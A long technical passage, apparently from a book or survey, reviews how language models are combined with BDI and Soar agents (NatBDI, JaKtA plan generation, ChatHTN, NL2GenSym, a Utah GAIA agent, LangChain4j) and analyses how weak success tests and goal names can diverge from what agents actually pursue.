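An AgentSpeak interpreter could not use such beliefs, because it could not match "the cupboard door is closed" to the condition "you see a closed cupboard". NatBDI passes both sentences to a language-inference model, a neural network trained to determine whether one sentence follows from another. NatBDI compares every condition in the plan's context with each belief separately, and the plan applies if every condition follows from at least one belief. A condition that follows only from two beliefs together therefore fails. For example, "you can reach the pot" would fail if the agent held one belief that the pot is in the cupboard and another that the cupboard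 is open.

When no plan applies, a policy trained by reinforcement learning picks a single action. Ichida and colleagues let it do this for up to 50 turns.

They tested the agent in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of primary-school science. The harder of their two tasks was to melt a substance, which required the agent to find it, put it in a suitable container and heat it. The scores below are averages over nine versions of this task, with a maximum of 1.

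| Plans in the library | Score | Part of the score earned by the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The averages for 13 plans are consistent with six complete successes and three failures in which the policy used all 50 turns and earned nothing. In some versions the stove was broken, which the plans did not cover, so the agent still failed for lack of a plan and the fallback did not help. The fallback did better on the easier task of putting a non-living thing in a container, scoring 0.66 without any plans. But ScienceWorld gives half the points for picking up a non-living thing, and most of the things lying around are non-living. With 30 plans the agent scored 0.98.

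The 13 plans produced a large gain, but they were unusually good plans. Ichida and colleagues worked from sample solutions from ScienceWorld's developers, and a program generated the rules for moving between rooms. They do not say whether the 13 plans include those rules, or how long the other plans took to write.

The choice of inference model mattered about as much as the number of plans. On a standard test of language inference, the largest model was right 90.8% of the time and a smaller one 84.6%. With the same 13 plans, the agent scored 0.67 with the larger model and 0.33 with the smaller one. One wrong judgment about a subgoal can end the whole attempt, so errors compound. If a task needs six correct choices of plan, an agent that makes each choice correctly 95% of the time will finish about 74% of its attempts, while one that is right 85% of the time will finish about 38%.

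A person can read a NatBDI plan without learning a programming language, which is an advantage. But with the greenhouse robot's AgentSpeak program, a person could work out by hand which plans were applicable. To do that in NatBDI, they would have to run the same inference model on the same sentences. A log could record which belief satisfied which condition, so that someone could judge afterwards whether the match made sense, but predicting the match from the text is much harder.

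### Writing the plan that is missing

In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025), Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues used a language model to write an agent's plans. The agent moves on a grid, one cell at a time in any of eight directions, and perceives the neighbouring cells. It has the goal `reach(home)` and no plans. They built it in JaKtA, the Kotlin framework for AgentSpeak-style agents, and changed it so that when it has no plan for a goal, it prompts the language model to write one instead of failing.

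The prompt contains:

- the goal, what it means, and a request for plans to achieve it;
- the goals, beliefs and actions that the agent can use;
- the agent's current plans, goals and beliefs;
- the purpose of the request and the constraints on the answer;
- the syntax of AgentSpeak;
- advice on planning, such as breaking a task into parts;
- an explanation of what a BDI agent is.

The model must answer in a simple structured format, which ordinary code converts into plans. No two new plans may have the same trigger and context. The plans should reuse the agent's existing goals and beliefs where these help, and they may introduce new ones. They may not introduce new actions, which is a useful safeguard because the agent can never issue a command that its programmers did not provide. This rule does not restrict the order in which the agent issues those commands.

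Ciatto and colleagues illustrate the kind of answer they want with plans that look roughly like this in the notation used for the greenhouse:

```
@arrived  +!reach(X) : there_is(X, here).
@adjacent +!reach(X) : there_is(X, D)     <- move(D).
@search   +!reach(X) : not there_is(X, _) <-
              ?random_free_dir(D); move(D); !reach(X).
```

If the object is in the agent's own cell, there is nothing left to do. If it is in a neighbouring cell, the agent moves there. Otherwise the agent takes a step in a random free direction and tries again. Because `X` is a variable, the plans work for any object. `random_free_dir` is a new goal without a plan, so the agent goes back to the model and gets:

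```
@pick     +?random_free_dir(D) : free(D) & not D = here.
```

All four plans look sensible, but the last one does not specify a random choice. It matches any free direction, so the agent's move depends on how the interpreter chooses among several matches. In the example by Ciatto and colleagues, the agent's beliefs list the free directions in the order north, north-west, north-east, west, east. An interpreter that always took the first match would send the agent north to the edge of an open grid and then west into the corner. There, the first free direction is east. One cell further on, west is free again and comes before east in the list, so the agent would step back and forth for ever unless it had come across its home on the way. No action would fail, and the agent would not request a better plan because it already has one. The same plan works if the interpreter chooses matches at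 random.

### Twenty attempts to get home

Ciatto and colleagues ran the experiment five times with each of four models:

| Model | Runs in which the agent got home | Plans per run | Misused goals per run | Misused beliefs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 60% | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

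GPT-4.1 was the only model that always succeeded, but it also misused a goal about once per run. Both are possible because the success rate only measures whether the agent got home. Ciatto and colleagues counted a goal as misused when the programmer had already defined it and a generated plan used it in a way that did not fit the programmer's English description. They do not say what GPT-4.1's misuse was.

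The goal `reach(X)` is described as the agent ending up at X, but a generated plan could treat it as done after one step in the right direction. If something keeps setting the goal again, the agent still gets home. But if a later plan is to reach the charger and then plug in, the agent would try to plug itself in halfway across the room. A test with a single destination would not reveal this error, which matters because the agent keeps its generated plans and reuses them.

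Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respected the descriptions and misused nothing, but still failed in six of their ten runs. Gemini's plans were the most general, since practically all of them used variables, but they worked least often. DeepSeek V3 invented an average of 1.6 beliefs per run. This is a separate risk, because an agent will never use a plan whose context requires a belief that no sensor or other plan ever adds.

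Five runs per model are too few to rank the models. A model that gets the agent home only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about one time in 20. All four models are also out of date, and current ones may well do better on such a small grid. The gap between reaching the destination and using the goals as described is a more lasting result, because it concerns what the test measures.

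Ciatto and colleagues conclude that language models can generate reusable plans. They infer this partly from the variables and partly from a comparison with an expert's plans. Another language model judged the comparison and gave GPT-4.1 the highest score, 0.60 out of 1. They did not measure whether a plan written for one goal later worked for another.

Generating a plan is also slow by BDI standards, since a reply can take several seconds. The recommended approach is to suspend only the intention that needs the plan, so that the agent can respond to other events while it waits. This handles the long-standing problem of limited time fairly well, unless the agent has no plan for the urgent event itself.

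### Checking a plan before keeping it

An agent that requests help only when it has no plan will not request it again after receiving a bad one. Ciatto and colleagues leave checking generated plans to future work. Such checks are difficult in AgentSpeak because its programs do not specify what an action is supposed to change. Ciatto and colleagues chose not to add that information because it takes a lot of work to write and is often unavailable.

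*Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extends ChatHTN, a hierarchical planner that uses ChatGPT to break a task into steps when its own library has no way to do so. In the paper's example, a drone has to rescue a survivor after a disaster. People have declared in advance that the task is complete when the survivor is at the safe haven, and have described the effects of flying, picking up and unloading.

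ChatGPT proposes a sequence of steps for taking Maria, a survivor, to the safe haven. The planner simulates the steps and rejects the sequence if a step is impossible or if Maria does not end up there. Otherwise, it works backwards from the result to find the conditions the steps require, such as Maria being where the drone is when it picks her up. It then replaces Maria and the location with variables and stores the result as a method, so it can plan the next survivor's rescue without querying ChatGPT. In two test domains, storing methods reduced the number of requests to ChatGPT without reducing the number of problems solved. Each request took seconds, whereas applying a stored method took a few hundred nanoseconds.

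ChatHTN's guarantee is much stronger than anything the grid agent had but, as with other planners, it depends on the declared effects being accurate. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* presents a tool that generates plans without a language model. Someone has to write the goal as a logical formula, and the tool then finds the actions an agent must take to satisfy it.

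### Rules for Soar

An impasse is a natural moment for a Soar agent to consult a language model, and the agent can check the reply against what it knows about its situation. James Kirk, Robert Wray and John Laird explored this approach in 2023 with a strategy called STARS. According to *NL2GenSym*, the agent analyses the model's responses, repairs them and selects among them, so that what it learns is consistent with its context. For example, a kitchen robot could reject the suggestion to put a bottle in the pantry because it knows of no pantry, and ask again. But it would have no grounds to reject a real cupboard that the family uses for something else, unless it already knew about that use.

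In *NL2GenSym*, the model writes the rules themselves. The system works in a loop:

1. A language model, the generator, reads a problem in ordinary English and writes Soar rules for it. It receives excerpts from a library of Soar documentation and examples.
2. Soar runs the rules.
3. A second model, the critic, reads the rules and a trace of the run, and suggests corrections.
4. The generator tries again. The system saves the best rules so far as examples.

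The test problems were 100 water-jug puzzles, such as measuring exactly one litre with a three-litre and a five-litre jug. A run counted as a failure if it had not found the answer after 500,000 decision cycles.

| Source of the rules | Solved, all 100 | Solved, 30 hardest | Average cycles when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 47% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 55% | 20% | 20,344 |
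| Qwen Max, one example | 66% | 47% | 20,670 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full loop | 86% | 77% | 14 |
| Qwen Max, full loop | 91% | 87% | 16 |

The shortest possible solutions averaged about eight cycles. Without an example, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Qwen Max produced a working set of rules.

The drop from 27,000 cycles to about 15 is impressive, but the hand-written rules were deliberately basic and had the agent wander through the puzzle more or less blindly. A Soar programmer who wanted efficient rules would presumably have told the agent not to return to a state it had already visited, which is one of the improvements the loop found. The generator also received the hand-written rules as its first example, so the loop was improving on a working solution that people had supplied. The experiment does not show what the loop could do with a problem nobody had solved in Soar before.

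Feedback from running the rules probably accounts for much of the improvement. When the researchers removed the critic, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points. However, some of that fall may come from a change of model, because the full-loop cycle figures they use for comparison are from Qwen Max, while their published settings list Gemini 2.5 Pro for the tests with parts removed.

### A faulty rule that passes every test

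One set of generated rules solves the puzzle of measuring two litres with jugs of four and nine litres. The rules prefer to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, and empty the large one only as a last resort. Following them by hand gives this sequence:

```
4-litre jug:  0  4  0  4  0  4  3  3  0  4  0  4  2
9-litre jug:  0  0  4  4  8  8  9  0  3  3  7  7  9
```

This makes 13 cycles if the start counts as a cycle, the same as the average *NL2GenSym* reports for these rules. The best possible solution takes 11.

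The set also contains a rule that is meant to stop the agent from emptying a jug that is already empty. In plain words, it reads:

```
IF     some jug contains 0 litres
       and the operator is to empty a jug
THEN   reject the operator
```

The rule does not require its two jugs to be the same one, so it forbids emptying any jug while another is empty. (Its name, "reject empty when full", does not fit either version.) The fault has no effect in this puzzle because the agent empties a jug only once, at the seventh move, when the other jug holds three litres. It can't do harm in any puzzle with two jugs, because emptying one while the other is empty only takes the agent back to the start. But if there were a third, empty jug, the rule would block the seventh move and this solution would no longer work.

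Someone who knows Soar's notation can find the mistake in a few minutes by reading the rules. Running them could not have exposed it, since they do solve the puzzle they were written for. This is a good argument for having the model write explicit rules instead of choosing each action itself. Explicit rules help only if somebody reads them, and the loop reached the published solutions after 9 rounds for this puzzle and 17 for another.

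The rules are also less general than they look. Those for jugs of seven and nine litres contain these volumes and the one-litre target as fixed values, whereas the library-and-kitchen rule that Soar learned by chunking had variables for the rooms and the target.

### Translating what people say

A language model can also translate between a person and the agent without changing the agent's rules. In *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) propose a household robot built around a Soar agent. The model would turn everyday English into simple commands, and the agent would relate them to objects it can see, check them against its memory and ask when in doubt. In one trial, ChatGPT left the phrase "make right" in a command. When Lindes and Skiker replied that this was too hard to understand, it produced "walk forward" and "turn right around counter".

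*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) tested whether ChatGPT could identify the cabinet or drawer that a phrase referred to, given a list of which objects in a simulated kitchen were next to which. The test used ten phrases and eight versions of the prompt. By a count of the published answers, 55 of the 80 were correct, and the best prompt got eight out of ten. ChatGPT always found "the drawer next to the fridge", but it identified "the second cabinet to the left of the microwave" in only two of eight attempts. A wrong answer was typically another real cabinet, such as number 8 instead of number 7, so the robot would have opened it without detecting the error.

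Lindes and Skiker suspect that the model handles the language well but the reasoning less well. They suggest having it turn each phrase into logical operations for the Soar agent to carry out. That is a sensible division of labour, but they tested ChatGPT directly, without a Soar agent, and assumed that the agent could supply the list of neighbours.

Another test shows how a language model can hide a gap in the knowledge people provide. ChatGPT was asked to rewrite a recipe for scrambled eggs using 12 kinds of command, including "pick up", "put down", "pour" and "stir". None of the 12 was for sprinkling or adding, so ChatGPT wrote "Pick up salt" and "Put down salt in bowl". A person would know what to do, but a robot that followed the commands literally might lower the salt cellar into the eggs. An older system would have stopped at the word "add" and reported it as unknown.

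### What happened to the bottleneck

People still have to supply knowledge to all of these systems, but less of it consists of plans.

| System | What the language model does | What people write | What can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatBDI (Ichida and colleagues) | Matches plan contexts to beliefs | Plans in English | Someone who reads the matches |
| Grid agent (Ciatto and colleagues) | Writes missing plans | Descriptions of goals, beliefs and actions | A parser, for errors of format only |
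| ChatHTN (Xu and Muñoz-Avila) | Breaks tasks into steps | Effects of tasks and actions | Simulation against those effects |
| *NL2GenSym* | Writes and criticises Soar rules | Reference material and a working example | Running the rules in Soar |
| Kitchen robot (Lindes and Skiker) | Translates instructions | A list of commands, and answers to the robot's questions | The agent's memory, or a person |

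Ciatto and colleagues say programmers are still needed to write the agent's first plans and to explain in English what every goal, belief and action means. They extended JaKtA so that programmers can put these explanations next to the code. They don't think a program could write the explanations, because it might get the programmer's intention wrong. Writing them is also knowledge engineering, even if it requires less training than writing AgentSpeak.

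None of these experiments measured how many hours people saved. For the grid agent, describing the goal, beliefs and actions takes more writing than the expert's solution, which is three short plans. The effort would be worthwhile for an agent with hundreds of goals that share the same beliefs and actions, because their descriptions and the general parts of the prompt can be reused for every goal. This seems quite likely to work, but nobody has tried it at the scale of SWARMM or TacAir-Soar.

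Checks also require knowledge. Someone had to define what it means to rescue a survivor before the planner could reject a bad rescue. A check for a water-jug puzzle is easy to write, because it only has to test whether the right jug contains two litres, but one for "tidy the kitchen" would be much harder. A language model can still draft a plan when people can't say exactly what counts as success, but they then have the least chance of catching a wrong plan automatically.

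If a language model supplies the plans, the typical failure is a wrong plan rather than a missing one. When the greenhouse robot had no plan for `!repaired(roof)`, Jason reported an error, and the programmer knew what to add. A generative agent would have some plan for the roof within seconds. In the grid experiment, nine of the 20 runs failed even though each model wrote at least two plans per run on average. When Lindes and Skiker asked ChatGPT where to store things, its answers put potatoes in the fridge and a house plant under perishable food. Generated answers are often good enough, which makes the bad ones harder to notice, and error messages will not help a developer much in finding them.

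### What a person can still inspect

Once a generated plan is in an AgentSpeak library, the interpreter runs it like any other plan. A person can read it and can still trace an action to its goal through the intention stack. This is a clear advantage over an agent whose next action comes straight from a model, because the agent will follow the same plan text the next time the goal comes up.

Tracing an action a week later takes more record-keeping when a language model generates the plans. The five runs with each model could produce five different libraries from the same program, so an investigator can no longer determine which plans the agent had from a saved copy of the source code. The log has to include the text of every generated plan and the time it entered the library. The prompt and model version would also be worth keeping, although they show only what the model received, not why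 it wrote each plan.

Whoever wrote a plan by hand can usually explain an odd condition in it. If a generated plan requires `not frost` before using the barrel, there may be nobody who knows whether the condition protects the pump or serves no purpose. The stack can also contain goals that no programmer defined, such as `random_free_dir`. A reader can and should look up the plan for such a goal.

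Editing a goal becomes more powerful when a language model can supply the plan. The AgentSpeak robot could do nothing with the goal `soaked(tray1)`, but an agent like the one Ciatto and colleagues built would request a plan from the model and probably water the tray more heavily. The owner could give it goals that nobody had prepared for, using any word the model can interpret. The amount of water would depend on how the model interprets "soaked", which the owner can find out beforehand only by reading the new plan.

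## A language model running the whole BDI cycle

In the hybrids described so far, the language model did one or two jobs and people or ordinary code did the rest. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes an agent from the University of Utah in which the model extracts the beliefs, states the goal, writes the plan, carries it out and later revises the plan library. Ordinary code runs the loop between calls to the model and does most of the checking.

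Lawton and colleagues want to keep small errors from compounding over a long task, the way wrong plan choices did in NatBDI. They hope that stored beliefs and a check after each step will catch errors before they spread.

The "self-awareness" in the title refers to a way of writing prompts. In each prompt, the researchers explain how later parts of the program will use the model's output, so that the model can write it in a suitable form. They say this reduces formatting errors, but they leave the comparison that would measure the benefit for future work.

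### Running to the Moon in seven phases

One of the test questions is about the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge. If he could keep up his record pace forever, how many thousand hours would he need to run from the Earth to the Moon at its closest approach? The expected answer is 17, meaning 17,000 hours. The agent handles the question as follows:

1. **Perceive.** The model writes two kinds of belief. Schema beliefs describe the type of problem, such as "task requires computing a ratio". Ground beliefs hold the particulars, such as rounding to the nearest 1,000 hours. The model also writes a desire, which is to calculate the time needed at Kipchoge's pace.
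2. **Formalize.** The model turns the desire into an intention, with a type, a goal in English, a list of values to find and a condition for success.
3. **Deliberate.** The model receives the whole plan library and looks for a plan that fits the intention and beliefs. If it finds none, it writes one.
4. **Execute.** The model carries out each step with a web search tool, a command line for arithmetic and a file reader. Steps that don't depend on each other run at the same time.
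5. **Verify.** After each step, the program checks a condition attached to that step, whether or not the model reported success. If the check fails, the agent returns to phase 3 with the beliefs it has gathered.
6. **Satisfy.** When all the steps are complete, the program checks the condition for the whole intention. If it isn't met, the agent plans again, up to a fixed number of cycles.
7. **Review.** After every third intention, the model reads a record of recent attempts and each plan's successes and failures. It then keeps, revises or removes each plan.

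In slightly simplified form, the plan for the Moon question is:

```
S1  fetch Kipchoge's marathon pace               -> denominator
S2  fetch the Moon's minimum distance            -> numerator
S3  divide numerator by denominator              -> raw_result
S4  round raw_result to the nearest 1000 hours   -> rounded_result
S5  give rounded_result as the final answer      -> final_answer
```

The name to the right of each step is the belief that step must create. At 20.9 km/h over about 356,400 km, S3 gives roughly 17,050 hours, which S4 rounds to 17,000. The benchmark's correct answer is 17, so the agent could follow this plan perfectly and still get no credit unless the model converted 17,000 to 17 at the end.

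Lawton and colleagues want a plan like this to work for similar questions, such as how many days a snail would take to cross the Sahara, so the schema beliefs leave out names and the slots have general labels like `numerator`. But Kipchoge still appears in S1 and the Moon in S2. A snail question could match the plan's type and context, and the agent would then have a step for fetching a marathon pace. The model also receives the current goal during each step and might correct the mistake, but it would have to depart from the plan to do so. In AgentSpeak, by contrast, the interpreter replaces a plan's variables with the specific tray or room.

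### A test that any answer passes

The success condition in this example is `ground_belief(final_answer) is known`. The program treats it as met when the belief store contains an entry named `final_answer`. The condition doesn't mention Kipchoge, the Moon or a length of time.

In the run without stored plans, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and returned 0.0003561723 hours, or about 1.3 seconds. Light takes that long to travel 384,400 km, the Moon's average distance from Earth, so the agent apparently used the wrong distance as well. The correct answer is about 48 million times larger. The agent divided correctly, and its result met the condition, which requires only an answer.

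The checks on individual steps have the same weakness. S1 passes if a belief named `denominator` exists, whatever its value. Lawton and colleagues estimate that about 90% of step conditions have this form. They encourage it in their prompts because the check takes almost no compute and, unlike a language model's judgment, its result can't be hallucinated. However, the model can still hallucinate the belief's value or retrieve the wrong one.

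The condition describes a state of the agent's own memory, although it looks like a declarative goal. The Utah agent's model writes the entry that the program checks for, so in practice the goal behaves much like a procedural one. By contrast, the greenhouse robot's test for moist soil at least depends on a sensor in the soil.

The design does allow stricter checks. For conditions that don't fit the simple form, the model can translate the condition and beliefs into Prolog, a logic programming language, and the program runs the result. If that isn't possible, a language model judges whether the condition holds. A programmer could also add a rule that a runner's speed must be below 30 km/h. Such checks couldn't establish that 17 is correct, but they could rule out impossible values, such as the speed of light. But the agent rarely used Prolog, and when it did, the model often wrote programs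 that wouldn't run.

### Five to seven correct answers out of 53

Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, reading files and doing arithmetic. They used the 53 public questions at Level 1, the easiest level, and Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion parameters.

| Run | Plans at the start | Attempts per question | Correct answers |
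|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | Up to 3 | 7 (13.2%) |
| Seeded | 52 | 1 | 5 (9.4%) |
| Non-seeded | 0 | 1 | 5 (9.4%) |

In the simulation run, the agent answered six questions correctly in the first round, one more in the second and no more in the third. After a wrong answer, a language model revised the plan for the next round. These revisions required the benchmark's answer key, which an agent in ordinary use wouldn't have.

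One extra correct answer is too little evidence for Lawton and colleagues' conclusion that repeated self-correction works. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that whether an agent gets a GAIA question right varies from run to run, partly because agents retrieve live search results. The first simulation round and the non-seeded run both started without plans, and they still differed by one question. Five correct answers out of 53 are compatible with a true success rate between about 4% and 20%.

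The stored plans clearly improved the agent's answer to the Moon question. With them, it looked up the right pace and distance and answered 16.95. The benchmark's answer was 17, so this scored zero, the same as the speed-of-light answer. But the plans came from the simulation run on the same 53 questions, so this doesn't show that they help with new ones.

Lawton and colleagues partly blame the lack of improvement on too little overlap between the stored plans and the types of question. This is surprising because the agent had built its plan library from those same questions. The plans may have been too specific, as the mention of Kipchoge suggests, or the model may have failed to recognise which plan to use.

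### The missing comparison

Nobody ran Qwen3-8B on these questions without the BDI cycle, so the results can't show whether the cycle helped or hurt. That comparison should be fairly easy, because the test program can run other kinds of agent. The planned experiments vary the prompts, the plans and the model, but none removes the cycle. Lawton and colleagues say that the agent used its tools too poorly for the scores to measure the value of a BDI design.

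For comparison, Lawton and colleagues cite Level 1 scores of about 30% for early agents based on GPT-4 and about 95% for people. *Agent KB* (2025) reports starting scores of at least 47% for six models, including Qwen-3 32B, a larger relative of the Utah model. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five newer models on the same 53 questions. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored between 70% and 85%, depending on the scaffold.

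Starace's results for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 are more useful for judging the Utah design. In one scaffold, the model wrote a complete plan, then carried it out, and scored 23%. In another, it took turns as planner, actor and rater, and scored 46% with the same tools. The rater judged whether the latest answer was correct and could send the agent back to planning. The Utah agent can also plan again, but its usual test would accept any answer.

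The two scaffolds differed in other ways, so the rater may not explain the whole gap. With Gemini and GPT-5.5, the two scaffolds scored almost the same at this level. On the harder Level 2 questions, Opus scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, after Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault. The simple loop had different tools, but the result still suggests that more structure can help a strong model. A small model may struggle with that structure. Qwen3-8B had to produce beliefs, conditions and plans in exact formats before it could answer anything, so the cycle could plausibly have lowered its score.

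### The right value under the wrong name

Bad retrieval was the most common failure, though Lawton and colleagues don't give counts. The agent also searched the web for data that was in an attached file, made arithmetic mistakes such as truncating decimals, and gave answers in the wrong format. Any language-model agent could fail in these ways. Two other failures come from how the BDI parts interact, and both involve names.

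Even the printed example uses several names for the same quantity:

| Phase | Name for Kipchoge's speed | Name for the Moon's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | `target_entity` | `target_entity` |
| Formalize | `kipchoge_pace` | `earth_moon_distance` |
| Plan in phase 3 | `denominator` | `numerator` |

A person can work out that these belong together, but the program matches exact names. When the agent merges new beliefs, it also keeps only one ground belief per name, so if two are called `target_entity`, one is likely to be lost.

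Suppose the model finds the correct pace in S1 but stores it as `marathon_pace`. The program looks for `denominator`, finds nothing and rejects the step. The step would have passed if the model had stored a wrong value, such as the speed of light, as `denominator`. Lawton and colleagues call the first case a "verification false positive" because the model reported success but the program found no matching belief, so the label can apply even when the stored value is correct.

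A wrong name can also deadlock the plan. If S3 is waiting for `denominator` and no step creates it, the plan is unfinished but no step is ready to run. Searching the web wouldn't help, because the agent may already have the number it needs.

Lawton and colleagues see an advantage in catching mismatched names immediately, before they cause hidden errors. That seems right, but these mismatches are harder to eliminate than in AgentSpeak, where a programmer can fix a misspelled goal once. The Utah agent's model may produce a new mismatch in its next plan. One remedy would be to let the model supply only the value and have ordinary code store it under the name in the plan. The researchers instead propose narrower steps and better prompts, which, unlike fixed names, might also improve retrieval.

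### What the stored goal lets a person do

The Utah agent is fairly easy to inspect after a failure. For each question, the program saves the tool calls, the answer and the final beliefs, goals and plans. Lawton and colleagues could therefore trace the wrong answer of 0.00036 hours to the search for the speed of light.

Reading the goal beforehand is less useful, because the English sentence and the success condition describe different things. Editing the goal also has an uncertain effect. If someone replaced Kipchoge with a snail after the model had written the plan, the model would receive the new goal together with a step for fetching Kipchoge's pace. The program doesn't determine which one the model follows, and either answer would satisfy the success condition. A verifier could probably prove that the loop stops after a fixed number of cycles, but it couldn't prove much about the answer.

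### Few learned goals in the wider field

Each question gives the Utah agent one desire, which becomes its intention, so the agent never has to choose between goals. A fuller BDI agent would generate several possible goals from its beliefs and current intentions, then commit to some of them.

Researchers have done little work on using machine learning for this part of the cycle. Of the 98 papers that Agiollo and Omicini surveyed, 81 deal with representing beliefs, with planning or with both. They found none on generating options. They count six works on representing goals in their text but list 15 in the accompanying table. Nine of those 15 store goals as vectors, lists of numbers that a person can't read as a goal. Several also deal with inferring what other agents want.

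Agiollo and Omicini suspect that unreliability discouraged work on using language models to generate options, since a model might propose irrelevant or impossible goals. They suggest letting a model propose options and a symbolic program check them. They also note that many recent agents already generate options implicitly, within a larger learned process. Someone inspecting such an agent has no separate list of the goals it considered and rejected.

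### BDI terms in current agent software

LangChain4j, a Java library for building language-model agents, now includes a ready-made BDI planner in a module that its developers still call experimental. Its guide, *Agents and Agentic AI*, defines beliefs as the variables that agents share. Each desire has a name, a priority, a fixed sequence of agents to run, and tests of whether the agent can pursue it now and whether it is satisfied. When the planner selects a desire, that sequence becomes the intention.

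The guide's example is a trading system with four desires. "Hedge risks" has the highest priority and becomes achievable when the market analysis recommends selling. The planner then interrupts any lower-priority work, runs the hedging agent, and later resumes the work where it stopped. A programmer can read these priorities next to the goals, an improvement on AgentSpeak, where a selection function may hide them.

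The goal "Hedge risks" counts as satisfied when the variable `hedgingStrategy` exists. If the system skips hedging, another agent writes "None" in that variable so that the next agent has something to read. If the recommendation later changed to "sell", the planner would treat the risks as hedged because the variable already exists. Developers can write a stricter test in Java, but the library's shortcut only checks that a named variable exists. In a related planner, described in LangChain4j's *Class GoalOrientedPlanner*, the goal is the name of the output to produce.

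LangChain4j's *Record Class Desire* describes a desire's name as a label for log messages and error reports, so changing the name wouldn't change what the planner does. The planner has no library of alternative plans. If a sequence finishes and its goal is still unsatisfied, the program stops with an error, whereas a Jason agent could try a failure plan. After a crash, the planner restarts the selected sequence from its first agent, according to LangChain4j's *Class BDIPlanner*. The trading example only produces recommendations, but a version that placed orders could place the same order twice after a restart.

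Nowaczyk uses the BDI terms to organise a design that he describes without building. He maps beliefs to an agent's memory, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its active plans and tool calls. The three designs assign the work quite differently:

| Part of the cycle | Lawton and colleagues | LangChain4j | Nowaczyk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Named entries, mostly written by the model | Shared variables | Memory that records where information came from |
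| Goals | One per question, written by the model | A list written by the developer | Goals from users, alerts or policies |
| Choosing a goal | No choice | Highest priority among achievable goals | Feasibility checks or human approval |
| Plans | Written and revised by the model | One fixed sequence per goal | Drafted by the model and checked by other components |
| When a plan fails | Plan again, up to a limit | Stop with an error if the goal is unsatisfied | Reconsider, or hand over to a person |

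Nowaczyk also wants goals to be unambiguous and measurable. The Utah agent's condition is both, since a program can always determine whether `final_answer` exists. A designer would still have to make sure the condition checks what the user asked for. In the Moon question, that includes whose speed the agent looked up.

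## Whether a goal's name says what the agent pursues

The Utah agent's goal described a run to the Moon, but the program's test accepted any answer. A goal's wording and the test for it are separate parts of a program, and an agent may be working toward something that matches neither.

The goal label is the name or sentence written in the agent's goal slot. The satisfaction test is the check the program uses to decide whether the agent has met the goal. The operative goal content is the outcome that the agent's behaviour heads toward across situations, including ones that haven't come up yet. A person can look up the label and usually the test, but no entry holds the operative content itself, so people must infer it from the whole program or from what the agent does.

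### A robot that puts goods back

Imagine a supermarket robot that puts away goods customers have left at the till. In simplified form, its program contains:

```
label:  in_place(returns)
test:   weight_on_trolley = 0
plan:   pick up an item from the trolley
        carry it to the nearest shelf with a gap
        put it in the gap
```

Someone leaves a jar of honey in the trolley. It belongs in aisle 9, but the robot puts it in the nearest gap, among the batteries in aisle 2. The program records the goal as achieved because its test requires only an empty trolley, although the goal's label describes a jar in aisle 9. The test would also pass if a shopper took the honey home.

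"Each item in the nearest gap" describes the robot's behaviour better than the goal's label or its test, an empty trolley. If a member of staff fills the gap among the batteries, the robot goes to the next nearest one. Tipping everything onto the floor would empty the trolley faster, but the robot never does this because its only plan takes each item to a shelf.

This could have happened without anyone being dishonest. Perhaps the programmer tried the robot in a small shop where every aisle had its own trolley. There, the nearest gap was almost always the right one, and an empty trolley meant that the goods were in place. When a larger shop with a single trolley bought the robot, filling the nearest gap, emptying the trolley and putting the goods in place no longer had the same result, but the robot's goal store looked the same as before.

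### McDermott's complaint

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned AI researchers about names like `in_place`, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is a name that reminds a programmer what a part of the program is for. Ireson-Paine explains, in a later commentary of the same title, that a mnemonic is wishful when it describes what the programmer would like the program to do instead of what it does.

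McDermott's examples of misleading names included GOAL and UNDERSTAND. A researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to prove, and may fool himself more than anyone else. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 does part of what understanding involves. He admitted to making this kind of mistake himself.

Programmers using BDI languages have many opportunities to give a goal a name that doesn't match what the agent pursues. Ciatto and colleagues note, without criticism, that the goal in an AgentSpeak trigger is often "simply a mnemonic name" for an event the agent may react to, and they describe the names of actions the same way. One would expect this of procedural goals.

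### Renaming every symbol

McDermott's advice can be turned into a test. Take a working program and replace every name the programmer chose with a meaningless token, using the same token for the same name throughout. The first two plans of the greenhouse robot become:

```
@g1   +g2(T)    : true   <- !g3(T).
@g4   +!g3(T)   : true   <- !g5(g6); g7(T).
```

The sensor must now report `g2` when a tray is dry, and the arm must pour when it receives `g7`. With those changes, the robot waters the seedlings exactly as before and still fails when the spout is blocked, so only people reading the program got any information from the word "moist".

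The exclamation mark is different because AgentSpeak's interpreter treats whatever follows it as something to find a plan for. That part of the idea of a goal is built into AgentSpeak but not into Soar, where a programmer could rename `target` as well.

Unlike renaming a symbol everywhere, editing it in one place can change what the agent does. If someone changes `tray1` to `tray2` only in the goal, the water goes to another tray, because `tray2` matches a different sensor report and a different position for the arm. Symbols affect behavior through their connections to plans, sensors and motors, not through their English meanings.

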